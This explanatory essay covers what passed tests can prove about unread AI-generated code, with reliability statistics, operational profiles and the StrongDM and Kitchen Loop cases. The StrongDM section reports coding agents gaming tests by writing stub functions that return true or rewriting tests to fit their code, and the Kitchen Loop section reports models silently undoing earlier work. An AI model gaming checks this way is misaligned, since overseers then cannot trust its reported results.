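# The limits of black-box testing as assurance for AI-generated work

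## Accepting AI work on test results alone

Black-box testing means running a program on inputs and judging its outputs without looking at how the program works inside. Software teams have usually paired it with inspection, in which a person or a tool examines the program itself. For example, one engineer writes a change, the tests run, and a colleague reads the change before it is added to the product. AI coding agents (language models that edit files, run commands and correct their own errors over many steps) have made this review harder to sustain because they write code faster than people can read it. Some teams now skip the review and accept a program, a patch or a numerical routine solely because it passed its tests.

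Reliability theory, the statistical study of how often things fail, deals with what a record of passed tests can prove and under what assumptions. Its conclusions apply to any finished piece of work that an AI hands over.

### Two teams that do not read the code

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems. The team, founded in July 2025, does not allow people to write or review code. According to StrongDM, people still set the intent, scenarios and constraints, and agents do the rest. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, attributes this approach to a late-2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 that began to build on its own correct work over long runs, whereas earlier models had accumulated errors until the product collapsed.

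StrongDM's AI team could not get far without tests, but ordinary tests were too weak because the agents took shortcuts. A function containing only "return true" passes a narrowly written test and does nothing else. An agent can also rewrite a test in the codebase to match the code. The team therefore moved to what it calls scenarios, which describe a user completing a task from start to finish and are often stored outside the codebase. A language model judges each run, and the team reports "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs through all the scenarios that probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working imitations of Slack, Okta, Jira and three Google services. The test environment is itself AI work, because agents wrote these imitations, largely from the services' public documentation, as Willison (2026) reported in *How StrongDM’s AI team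 build serious software* after a visit in October 2025.

StrongDM compares the resulting code to the weights of a neural network, which are opaque numbers whose correctness can be inferred only from outside behaviour. Osmani, in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, calls this arrangement a "dark" factory, after manufacturing plants that run with the lights off because only machines work there. Willison thought security software "the last thing you would expect" a team to build this way. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* adds that the builder and the judge may share blind spots, and that no industry standard defines how high a satisfaction score must be. McCarthy's account gives neither a score nor a count of failures in use, so it is evidence that a team works this way but very little evidence of how well the software works.

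Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, makes the general argument at more length, modeling it on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by a sufficiently demanding test without settling how it thinks. When an agent writes thousands of lines a day, Roy argues, a team can either read every line, which scales poorly, or build tests so rigorous that passing them is reason enough to trust the code. That trust depends entirely on the tests, so Roy asks for tests whose results the code's author cannot fake. For trading software, one of Roy's two products, a full test compiles the action, executes it on a local copy of a blockchain, reads the output, and checks that account balances changed by exactly the expected amount. Without the balance check, a test can pass even when the software does the wrong thing.

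Roy describes a weak test suite for a service that an agent built to replay trading strategies on past data. All 38 unit tests (small tests of single pieces of code) passed, but nobody had started the service and sent it a request. Anyone who did would have found that it accepted every job and immediately failed it, because the agent had never connected the data sources. Roy's remedy is to make the agent write step-by-step instructions that a user could follow, and then to give them to a fresh, deliberately weak model that has seen none of the code.

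Roy reports no regressions (changes that broke something that used to work) across seven weeks, 285 rounds of work and 1,094 accepted changes. This counts only regressions that the automated check detected, and Roy does not claim that the code is free of bugs. Roy also writes that models merging conflicting edits sometimes silently undid earlier work, and that a person had to notice and reverse it, which suggests that the automated check missed some regressions. The Kitchen Loop is a less pure case of accepting work on test results alone than StrongDM's factory, because other AI models review each change before it goes in, although people do not read the code. Roy rules the method out where nobody can observe the right answer, where success is a matter of taste, where nobody can list what the product should do, and where failures are irreversible and no strong outside check exists.

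### How much AI code goes unread

AI now writes about half of all code, according to data from the security company Veracode reported in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026). The 56% in the title is the share of AI-generated code that passed Veracode's security tests. It is harder to establish how much of the code AI writes is read by a person, and published figures range from nearly all of it to very little.

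*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey, funded by a vendor of AI review tools, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In the survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. But 58% said they understand the code's intent and not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. At 47% of respondents' organizations, agents review their own code.

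On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, a pull request is a proposed change that others can comment on and merge into a project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. AI alone had reviewed 59% of the rest, so about 16% of all the agents' pull requests had a recorded review involving a person. Much of this lack of review reflects the choice of projects, though. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' requests lacked any review, compared with 35% of the human ones.

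Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human work. They warn that the comparison with human work can reverse depending on whether the developer who started the agent is counted as an independent reviewer.

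Two smaller studies suggest different levels of review for agents' pull requests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 89% of agents' pull requests and 95% of human ones received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent requests by hand and found neither a visible exchange of feedback nor edits by a reviewer in 79% of them.

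These records don show whether anyone read the change. A developer can study a change and merge it without commenting, and a reviewer can write "looks good to me" without opening the file. In the most recent public count, about one in seven merged agent changes had no recorded human review, and the survey suggests that partial reading is far more common than no reading at all.

Teams are under pressure to read less of the code they accept. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autonomous agents increased code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. In the survey that Kerner reported, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

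### How fixed code can have a failure probability

Suppose a company asks a coding agent for a function that takes a supplier's invoice, with its amount, currency, due date and agreed discount, and returns the sum to pay. The company runs the function on 300 sample invoices, every answer is right, and nobody reads the code.

Suppose also that the code treats every currency as divisible into hundredths. The yen is not, so on a yen invoice the function returns a sum that is wrong by a factor of 100. This assumption is a fault, meaning a defect in the artifact. A failure is a wrong result that occurs when an input triggers a fault. Here the fault is present from the first day, but no failure occurs until the first yen invoice. Roy reports a real fault of this type, in which a piece of the trading software silently treated every token as having 18 decimal places and miscalculated balances for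 tokens that use another number. Each use of the function by the company is called a demand. Testers also need a test oracle, which is whoever or whatever decides whether each answer is right. It could be an accountant, a written rule, the company's previous program, or another AI model.

A bearing fails because it wears out. The payment function never wears out, and if the company runs it twice on the same invoice it returns the same sum twice. The element of chance comes from outside, in the invoices. Nobody at the company knows which invoice will arrive next, but some kinds arrive more often than others, and the probability distribution over all the inputs that the function will meet in use is its operational profile. Write Q(x) for the probability that the next invoice is x, and let w(x) be 1 if the function returns a wrong sum for x and 0 if it returns the right one. The probability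 of failure on demand, or pfd, is then

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_x Q(x)\,w(x).$$

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the total probability of all the inputs on which the function fails. If the function fails only on invoices in yen, and one invoice in 2,000 is in yen, the pfd is 0.0005. At 50 payments an hour, around the clock, the company can expect a failure rate of 0.025 an hour, or one failure every 40 hours. Failure rate is the natural measure for software that runs continuously.

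The pfd depends on both the code and the environment it runs in. If the company takes on Japanese suppliers and one invoice in ten is now in yen, the pfd rises from 0.0005 to 0.1, even though the function hasn't changed. If no invoices are in yen, the pfd is zero, even though the fault is still there. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes a real case. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that took down 8.5 million Windows systems. In Shaw's paraphrase, the company first explained that it had validated the code in February, that the code had been fine for months, and that only data had changed.

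Artifacts that contain a language model can answer the same input differently on different runs, which is why McCarthy scores a fraction instead of a pass or fail. The formula still holds if w(x) is the probability of a wrong answer on x.

The formula does not describe the company's uncertainty about the pfd itself. The payment function has a definite pfd, but the company does not know it because it does not know about the yen. Test results are evidence about the pfd, but they can mislead by chance. A random sample of 300 of the company's invoices would contain no yen invoice about 86% of the time.

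### Three claims about one function

After the tests pass, someone at the company might say any of the following:

- This function returned the right sum on these 300 invoices.
- This function will return a wrong sum on fewer than one in 10,000 of the invoices it meets.
- This AI usually writes good payment functions.

People easily move from one of these claims to another, although the claims are about different things. The statement about the 300 invoices describes past results. It is true if the oracle judged correctly, and it covers no other invoice. The 38 passing tests in Roy's example supported a claim of this type, as does Roy's zero for regressions.

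The statement about one invoice in 10,000 is a claim about the function's probability of failure on demand (pfd). It covers untried invoices that the function will process over the rest of its working life, so it has to be inferred from the tests. A smaller claimed pfd needs more passed tests to support it.

The statement about the AI concerns a whole population of artifacts. Coding benchmark scores and Veracode's 56% are both statements of this type. Bhati points out that a benchmark score does not certify that work is ready for release, because a benchmark usually starts from a well-formed task and ends when a hidden set of tests passes, while a company starts from incomplete requirements and has to deal with the consequences of the result. Even if a company knew exactly that 95 of every 100 functions from a model were free of faults, it could not tell from that average whether the function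 it received was one of the other five.

To accept the function without reading its code, the company needs a numerical claim about the pfd for its own mix of invoices. How low the pfd must be depends on what happens after a mistake. Shaw argues that the confidence required in a system should rise with the harm a failure can do and with the degree of automation, because automation makes people less likely to notice a failure in time. A function whose output a clerk checks against the invoice can therefore have a much higher pfd than one that sends the money itself. Even a low pfd doesn't establish that the company asked for the right thing, since a function that reliably applies a mistaken discount policy is still unfit for its purpose.

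StrongDM's satisfaction score has the right form for such a claim because it is a fraction of successful uses. It would estimate one minus the pfd if the mix of scenarios matched customers' real use and the judging model were right. McCarthy does not say that the mix matches. Roy deliberately uses a different mix in his loop, with 30% of scenarios testing single features, 50% testing combinations and 20% testing things the product cannot yet do. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but the share of scenarios that pass then does not estimate how often customers meet a failure.

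The company's code has given 300 correct answers in testing, but nobody has read it, and it is about to process real invoices. How low a probability of a wrong payment can the company claim from those results, with what confidence, and under which assumptions about the tests, the invoices and the AI that wrote the code?

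## How many passed tests a failure-rate claim needs

From 300 correct answers, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the payment function's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below one in 100. This claim is weak because, at 50 payments an hour, a function with a pfd of one in 100 would send a wrong payment every two hours on average. Even this claim is justified only if the company drew the 300 invoices at random from the kind it will receive, the oracle judged every answer correctly, and the function handles each invoice independently of earlier ones.

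### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the function's pfd is p. It then passes one randomly drawn test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the pfd is one in 100, the chance of passing all 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A function with a higher pfd would pass them all even less often. So either the pfd is below one in 100 or the company has seen something that happens less than one time in 20.

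To claim with confidence C that the pfd is below p, testers need enough passed tests that 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is at least C. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, give this rule to suppliers of the European Space Agency. Solving for n gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p},$$

because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3.0 and −ln 0.01 is about 4.6, a claim needs roughly 3/p passed tests for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

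| Claimed pfd | Passed tests for 95% confidence | Passed tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Claiming a pfd ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. To claim one wrong payment in 10,000, the company needs to test about 30,000 invoices, a hundred times as many as it ran. The yen fault affects one invoice in 2,000, so the chance that 30,000 random invoices would all miss it is about three in ten million.

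These counts assume that every test passes. If one test fails and the software isn't changed, the number of tests needed to support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 at 99% confidence rises from 4,603 to 6,636 (Littlewood and Wright, 1997, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*).

For software that runs continuously, the same calculation counts hours instead of tests. Software that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so a claim of at most λ failures per hour requires about 3/λ hours without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4.6/λ for 99%. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives about 46,000 hours of testing for 99% confidence in an average of 10,000 hours between failures, which takes more than five years if only one copy runs.

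### What "confidence" means here

In classical statistics, "95% confidence" describes the method used to compute the bound, not the probability that this function's pfd is below it. Littlewood and Wright explain that 95% of the bounds testers might compute this way will lie above the true pfd. Suppose the company asks a coding agent for 100 different payment functions, and every one has a pfd of exactly one in 100. About five of them will still pass 300 tests. The company could then make the 95% claim about each of those five, and all five claims would be false.

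To get a probability about one particular function, an assessor must assign probabilities to the possible pfds before any testing, called a prior, and update them on the results. Littlewood and Wright use a prior that treats every pfd from zero to one as equally likely. With that prior, they find that 4,602 passed tests give a 99% probability of a pfd below one in 1,000. This is one test fewer than the classical count, so the natural reading causes little error in this case. An assessor who initially thought the function less reliable would need more tests.

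They also warn against treating a function that passes as if its pfd really were one in 1,000, a view they call "dangerously misleading". The remaining 1% covers every pfd from one in 1,000 up to certain failure, and the bound gives no information about where in that range the function might be. They would rather ask how likely the function is to get through a stated amount of future work. With the same prior, after n passed tests the chance of no failure in the next m demands is

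$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 4,602 passes, this gives a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands, but only 82% for the next 1,000. After 300 passes, the company has about an even chance of processing the next 300 invoices, which is six hours of work, without a failure.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already found the same pattern for software that runs continuously. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor began by treating every failure rate λ as equally likely. The failure-free run makes high rates less plausible, and the probability density for λ becomes t₀e^(−λt₀). A program with rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all the possible rates gives

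$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A thousand hours of testing without a failure support only an even chance of another thousand without one. For a 95% chance of surviving some period, the program must already have run without failure for 19 times that period. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

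One can object that nobody is this ignorant about a program before testing it, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that their prior is "rather unrealistic". So they also consider an assessor who has real prior beliefs and wants a 50% chance that the program will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. In their example, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46% before the test. Passing the test raises it to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the assessor's prior beliefs.

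### A million years of testing

Regulators usually require a critical system on a civil aircraft to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Also in 1993, two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing a requirement like this would take. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat the program as a black box and require a failure probability of at most one in a billion over a 10-hour flight. A flight-control program reads its sensors many times a second, so its failure probability on each input has to be far smaller than that. If it receives K inputs an hour and fails on each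 with probability p, the probability P of at least one failure in t hours is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Ktp}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{Kt}.$$

At ten inputs a second, a 10-hour flight contains 360,000 inputs. The program can then fail on no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them, or about three inputs in a million billion.

Testers traditionally check a requirement like this with a life test, in which they run copies of the system under real conditions and wait for failures. A program that just meets the requirement fails once in 10 billion hours on average. With n copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 10 billion hours divided by n.

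| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even 114 years is too optimistic, because a test that stops at the first failure barely separates good programs from bad ones. Butler and Finelli calculate that if such a test is set up to reject a good program only 5% of the time, it will accept a program ten times worse than required more than half the time. To reduce that to about 1%, testers must wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. The zero-failure bound requires 30 billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one failure in 10 billion hours, which also takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that these systems cost so much that testers rarely have more than ten copies.

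These numbers depend heavily on how often the system has to act and how quickly testers can run it. If one test takes R hours, the expected time to the first failure is R/p, or about RKt/P. Butler and Finelli hold the requirement fixed, assume each test takes a tenth of a second, and vary only the number of inputs the system receives in use.

| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
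| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

The system in the last row acts once a month, so it has only about one chance in 73 of having to act during a given 10 hours. It can therefore fail on one demand in 14 million and still meet the requirement. At a tenth of a second each, 14 million tests take 16 days.

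Butler and Finelli did not think this exception helped much. Testers cannot choose how often a system acts, and a flight-control program needs at least ten inputs a second. Systems that act less often usually do more computing each time, so a tenth of a second is optimistic for them. Judging an answer can also take much longer than producing it.

### Three billion tests in 50 minutes

Much of the software that people now ask AI to write falls within that exception. The payment function handles only 50 invoices an hour, and a computer might run it in a millisecond. Suppose the company will tolerate one wrong payment in ten years of round-the-clock use. That is one in about 4.4 million payments, so it needs about 13 million passed tests for 95% confidence. At a millisecond each, one processor core can run them in under four hours. Even the three billion tests needed for a pfd of one in a billion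 would take only 50 minutes on 1,000 cores.

It is therefore practical to run enough tests on a fast, stateless function (one that keeps nothing from one input to the next). Ashmore reached a similar conclusion at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory after testing a control algorithm already in service (*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, 2014). Ordinary hardware ran 320 tests a second on each core. At that speed, one core needs about four hours to run the 4.61 million tests that support a pfd of one in a million at 99% confidence. Most of that time went on running the oracle, an executable version of the specification. Without it, each core could run about a million cases a second.

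Some functions have so few possible inputs that testers can try them all. Ashmore's example function takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which makes 134 million combinations. 32 cores could test them all within a day. No input would then be left untested, so the testers would not need statistical inference.

Testing time becomes an obstacle again when tests are slower. If StrongDM's team runs 3,000 of its whole-task scenarios an hour, supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 takes ten hours, one in a million takes six weeks, and one in a billion takes 114 years. Flight control is an intermediate case. The requirement that Butler and Finelli studied needs about a million billion passed inputs for 95% confidence. At a millisecond each, a million cores could run them in about two weeks, provided that a simulated aircraft could supply realistic inputs a hundred times faster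 than a real one. In 2014 Ashmore thought that millions of hours of testing for real-time software stretched plausibility. Whether such testing is feasible now depends more on the simulator than on the number of hours.

Littlewood and Strigini largely accept this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their 1993 paper 20 years on. They write that faster and cheaper computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle and the test harness (the code that runs the tests and records the results) can be trusted completely.

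More tests do not remove doubts about the test harness itself. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that a mistake in the harness makes it compare each answer with itself. A harness with that mistake passes everything, so three billion passes would not lower that 1%. The company would then learn more from running a few deliberately wrong answers through the harness than from another billion tests. Teams that let agents build the test environment, as StrongDM did, have more reason than most to check it.

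The 2011 review also corrects a common misreading of the original paper, which other writers often cite as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, usually a pfd of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini say they set no such limit and that "claiming that the same limits apply to all systems would be absurd". They calculated how much failure-free operation each claim needs at each level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether that much testing was feasible for them. They still think some requirements are too strict for any feasible test to confirm. For example, one reactor planned for Britain needed a protection system with a pfd of one in a billion. If simulating one emergency took a minute, three billion simulations would occupy 1,000 cores for nearly six years.

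### The case against probabilities for software

Some safety engineers reject the whole calculation. Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners they respect who are "dead set against" failure probabilities for software, and who think asking for them wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. Daniels and Tudor (2022) make the case in detail in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails. But the formula (1 − p)ⁿ also requires the probability of success to be the same on every run, and they deny that it usually is.

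Their simplest example is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter returns to zero after 65,535, and the program then gives a wrong answer. After 65,535 successful runs, the zero-failure bound supports 95% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below about one in 22,000, even though the next run is certain to fail. In another example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and it fails the next day. They also object to adding up hours from many copies, since a million copies that each run for an hour give no assurance about the second hour.

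Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that these examples break the method's conditions. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same probability of success each time. Before doing any statistics, an engineer has to define a trial, with a fixed starting state, an input and an outcome. If the program's memory is reset before every trial, the counter never reaches its limit. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, and tests that used only past dates did not sample future ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call that a textbook mistake and no reason to give up statistical evidence.

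The critics have the stronger argument about running time. Ladkin treats testing one copy a million times as practically the same experiment as testing a million copies once each. That is right if every trial starts from a reset and lasts as long as real use does. But a program that runs for months without a restart can slowly fill its memory or overflow a counter. One-hour tests would not show this, however many were run, so each trial of that program has to last for months.

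The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Daniels and Tudor allow that the method may suit a safety interlock that keeps no memory between uses. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the simple model does not fit every system, and that nobody can show a rate of one failure in a billion hours for aircraft software before it enters service. They point to the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, whose software protection system needed a pfd of only one in 1,000 because a simpler hard-wired system backed it up. Engineers eventually demonstrated that figure with high confidence through statistical testing. Emergencies there are rare and far apart, so treating them as independent trials is reasonable.

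Daniels and Tudor would instead rely on good development practice and formal proof. They cite nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software built to the aviation standard failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a vague statistical argument. To make it properly, its supporters would have to estimate how often the standard produces software that is reliable enough. Giving up on numbers also has a drawback. Ladkin describes a maker of industrial sensors whose software has not failed in decades but predates the current safety standard. Under that standard, the company would have to replace it with new software that has no record.

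The objection is stronger for code that nobody has read than for a reactor. Engineers at a nuclear plant know what data their protection system stores and what inputs it takes, but the company doesn't know this about its payment function. The function may check today's date to decide whether a discount still applies, in which case three billion tests run in 50 minutes all test the same day. Faster testing makes this worse because the same number of tests covers fewer dates.

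The company can deal with part of this from outside. It can start a fresh copy of the function for every test, block its access to stored files and the network, and set the clock to a date drawn from the years in which it expects to use the function. It must run the function under the same restrictions when it pays real invoices. This makes each test slower, but at a tenth of a second each, the 13 million tests needed to support a claim of one wrong payment in ten years would still take 1,000 cores about 22 minutes.

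## Drawing test inputs from the conditions of use

Those 13 million tests support a claim about the company's payments only if the test invoices resemble the invoices it will pay. A short script could generate 13 million invoices in dollars, all for round amounts and without discounts, and the function might get every one right. The company would still know almost nothing about how the function handles its own mix of invoices.

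To estimate the probability of failure on demand (pfd), testers have to draw their inputs from the operational profile. John Musa, a software manager at AT&T's Bell Labs, turned this into a procedure that industrial teams could follow.

### Musa's operational profile

Musa's usual example is Fone Follower, a disguised version of a real AT&T service that forwards a subscriber's calls to wherever the subscriber plans to be. Testers start by listing everyone and everything that can set the system to work: the subscribers, the telephone network, and the system itself, which checks its own database. Next they list the operations that each of these can start. Briand (2010), in lecture slides on the method, gives 20 to several hundred operations as typical. The testers then estimate how often each operation occurs. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity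 Model*, gives a profile that comes to this when similar operations are grouped:

| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Process a voice call (five kinds) | 0.74 |
| Process a fax call | 0.15 |
| Enter phone numbers | 0.10 |
| Check part of the number database | 0.009 |
| Add or delete a subscriber | 0.001 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

Testers often object that nobody knows these numbers. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article on the testers' website StickyMinds, Musa replies that the business side of the company usually has the data. An earlier release or a similar system has usage records, and a new product rarely gets approved without a business case that estimates how much people will use each function. Where there is no such data, testers can make a reasonable guess.

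They then divide the tests in the same proportions, so about 15% of the Fone Follower tests are fax calls. If they draw the tests at random, the fraction that fail estimates the pfd. If none fail, the zero-failure bound applies, and 500 passes support 95% confidence in a pfd below about one in 170.

Software can fail a few times in testing and still be accepted. The target for Fone Follower was four failures per million calls. Failures came after 187,500, 312,500 and 1.25 million calls. Under the rules of Musa's acceptance chart, the testers were to continue after the first two failures and accept the software at the third. When the software comes from a supplier, Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, call for the supplier and the customer to agree on the profile before such a test.

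Musa's method departs from the true proportions in two ways. It gives extra tests to critical operations such as hardware recovery, which 500 proportional tests would almost certainly miss, and it chooses among the kinds of input within each operation with equal probability. As with Roy's mix of scenarios, the fraction of failed tests then no longer estimates the pfd. Suppose the payment function handles 20 currencies and fails on every yen invoice but no others. If testers choose among the currencies equally, one test in 20 fails, which suggests a pfd of 0.05. The true pfd is 0.0005, because only one invoice in 2,000 is in yen.

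Testers can correct for this by weighting the results. If kind k makes up a share P_k of real use, and f_k of the n_k tests of that kind fail, then

$$\text{estimated pfd} = \sum_k P_k\,\frac{f_k}{n_k}.$$

For the yen fault this gives 1/2,000 × 1, or 0.0005. The correction requires knowing the true shares and drawing tests at random within each kind.

### Tests chosen to find faults

Most testers try the inputs they think most likely to break the program, such as a zero amount, an odd currency or a due date on 29 February, rather than sampling from a profile. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this debug testing and ask when it leaves users with a more reliable program than operational testing, which samples from the profile.

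Suppose the program has one fault. A random input from real use triggers it with probability q, and a debug test triggers it with probability d. If the testers notice every failure and repair the fault perfectly, then after T tests the expected pfd is

$$q(1-q)^T \ \text{with operational testing, and}\quad q(1-d)^T \ \text{with debug testing.}$$

Debug testing is better whenever d is larger than q. For the yen fault, q is 0.0005, while d is 0.05 for a tester who picks currencies evenly. A hundred tests chosen this way find the fault 99% of the time, compared with 5% for a hundred random invoices.

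When a program has several faults, debug testing can find many failures and still do little for users. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one large fault, which affects 1% of uses, and five small ones, which each affect 0.1%. To reduce the probability of failure on demand from 0.015 to 0.01, testers must find either the large fault or all five small ones. With six tests, a debug tester whose good intuition gives an even chance of hitting each small fault finds at least one failure 97% of the time, while an operational tester does so only 9% of the time. Yet the debug tester reaches the target 4% of the time and the operational tester 6%. Frankl and colleagues use the term "debugger's nightmare" for testers continuing to find and fix faults that users would hardly ever have met.

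The better method can also change as testing goes on. In another of their examples, a program has one fault that debug tests find easily and 19 smaller ones that debug tests almost never hit. Debug testing gives the lower expected pfd until about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, operational testing has brought the pfd down to 0.0007, while it remains at 0.0019 with debug testing.

These examples are constructed and do not establish which method is usually better, but the paper's point about evidence does not depend on them. When testers choose inputs in any way other than sampling from the profile, the failure rate in testing has "no necessary relation" to the failure rate in use. Debug testing might make a program extremely reliable, but it cannot show that it has done so. The company should therefore use fault-finding tests to improve the function, then count only random draws from its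 own mix of invoices towards the claim.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose the company learns about the yen, and the agent adds a special case for it. The code still treats the Kuwaiti dinar, which divides into thousandths, as if it divided into hundredths. One invoice in 100,000 is in dinars. If the company tests 30,000 random invoices, there is a 74% chance that none of them is in dinars. Every test then passes, and the company claims with 95% confidence that the pfd is below one in 10,000. The claim is true, since the pfd is one in 100,000, or about one wrong payment every 12 weeks.

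The company then expands into Kuwait, and one invoice in 100 is in dinars. The pfd is now one in 100, a thousand times higher, and a wrong payment goes out every two hours. The code hasn't changed, and there was no mistake in the statistics. Testing 300 random invoices from the new mix would have had a 95% chance of triggering the fault.

A general bound shows how much damage a change in the profile can do. Let Q be the profile used in testing and Q′ the new one, and suppose that no input is more than M times as likely under Q′ as under Q. Then

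$$\text{pfd}' = \sum_x Q'(x)\,w(x) \;\le\; M\sum_x Q(x)\,w(x) = M\cdot\text{pfd}.$$

In the dinar example M is 1,000, and the pfd rises by the full factor because the fault affects exactly the inputs that became more common. To keep the claim of one in 10,000 under every mix with an M of up to 1,000, the company needs 1,000 times as many passing tests, or 30 million. At a millisecond each, one core can run them in about eight hours.

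If the new profile includes any input that could not occur in testing, M is infinite and this bound is useless. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the example of industrial software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of input values switches this mode on, and the supplier's operating records contain no such combination. If it occurs occasionally at a new customer's plant, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the two profiles otherwise match. Ladkin concludes that past and future profiles must be identical.

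That is stricter than necessary. Set aside the inputs that become more than M times as likely, and let ε be their total share of the new profile. Even if the program fails on every one of them,

$$\text{pfd}' \le M\cdot\text{pfd} + \varepsilon.$$

In Kuwait, every kind of invoice except those in dinars is slightly rarer than before, so M can be 1, and ε is 0.01. The company could have worked out before expanding that the pfd might be as high as 0.0101, which is very close to the true value. It could also have kept ε near zero by adding a simple check that sends any invoice in an unfamiliar currency to a clerk before it reaches the function.

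The bounds also show which errors in a profile matter. Musa puts fax calls at 15% of Fone Follower's use in one account and 17% in the other, a discrepancy that can change the pfd by only about 13%. But someone who puts hardware recovery at one in a million could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 at a site with a poor power supply. Musa argues that a profile with errors is still far better than none, and that is true for deciding where to spend effort. A claim of a low pfd depends much more on the rare operations, whose frequencies are the hardest to estimate.

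Such errors occur in practice. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes how Bell Labs used a profile to guide the testing of a large industrial system. The system's reliability in customer trials differed from the prediction, which the paper attributes to a difference in profiles.

### Rescaling a claim from the code that runs

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) proposes a partial solution. A tool counts how often each block of code runs per test, first under the test profile and then under the new one. If a block runs ten times as often in use, Bishop assumes a fault in it will cause failures ten times as often. Averaging this ratio over all the blocks, weighted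 by their length, gives a factor by which to raise the bound on the failure rate.

Bishop tried this on a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. In 10,000 tests that mostly used mid-range sensor values, six usable blocks of code never ran. Moving from those tests to a profile full of extreme values raised the bound by a factor of 346, compared with only 1.2 when the original tests spread their values evenly. The measured failure rates of the program's 12 known faults stayed within the rescaled bounds for the profile changes that Bishop plotted. Bishop still recommends testing with a realistic profile and adding tests for the code that it rarely runs.

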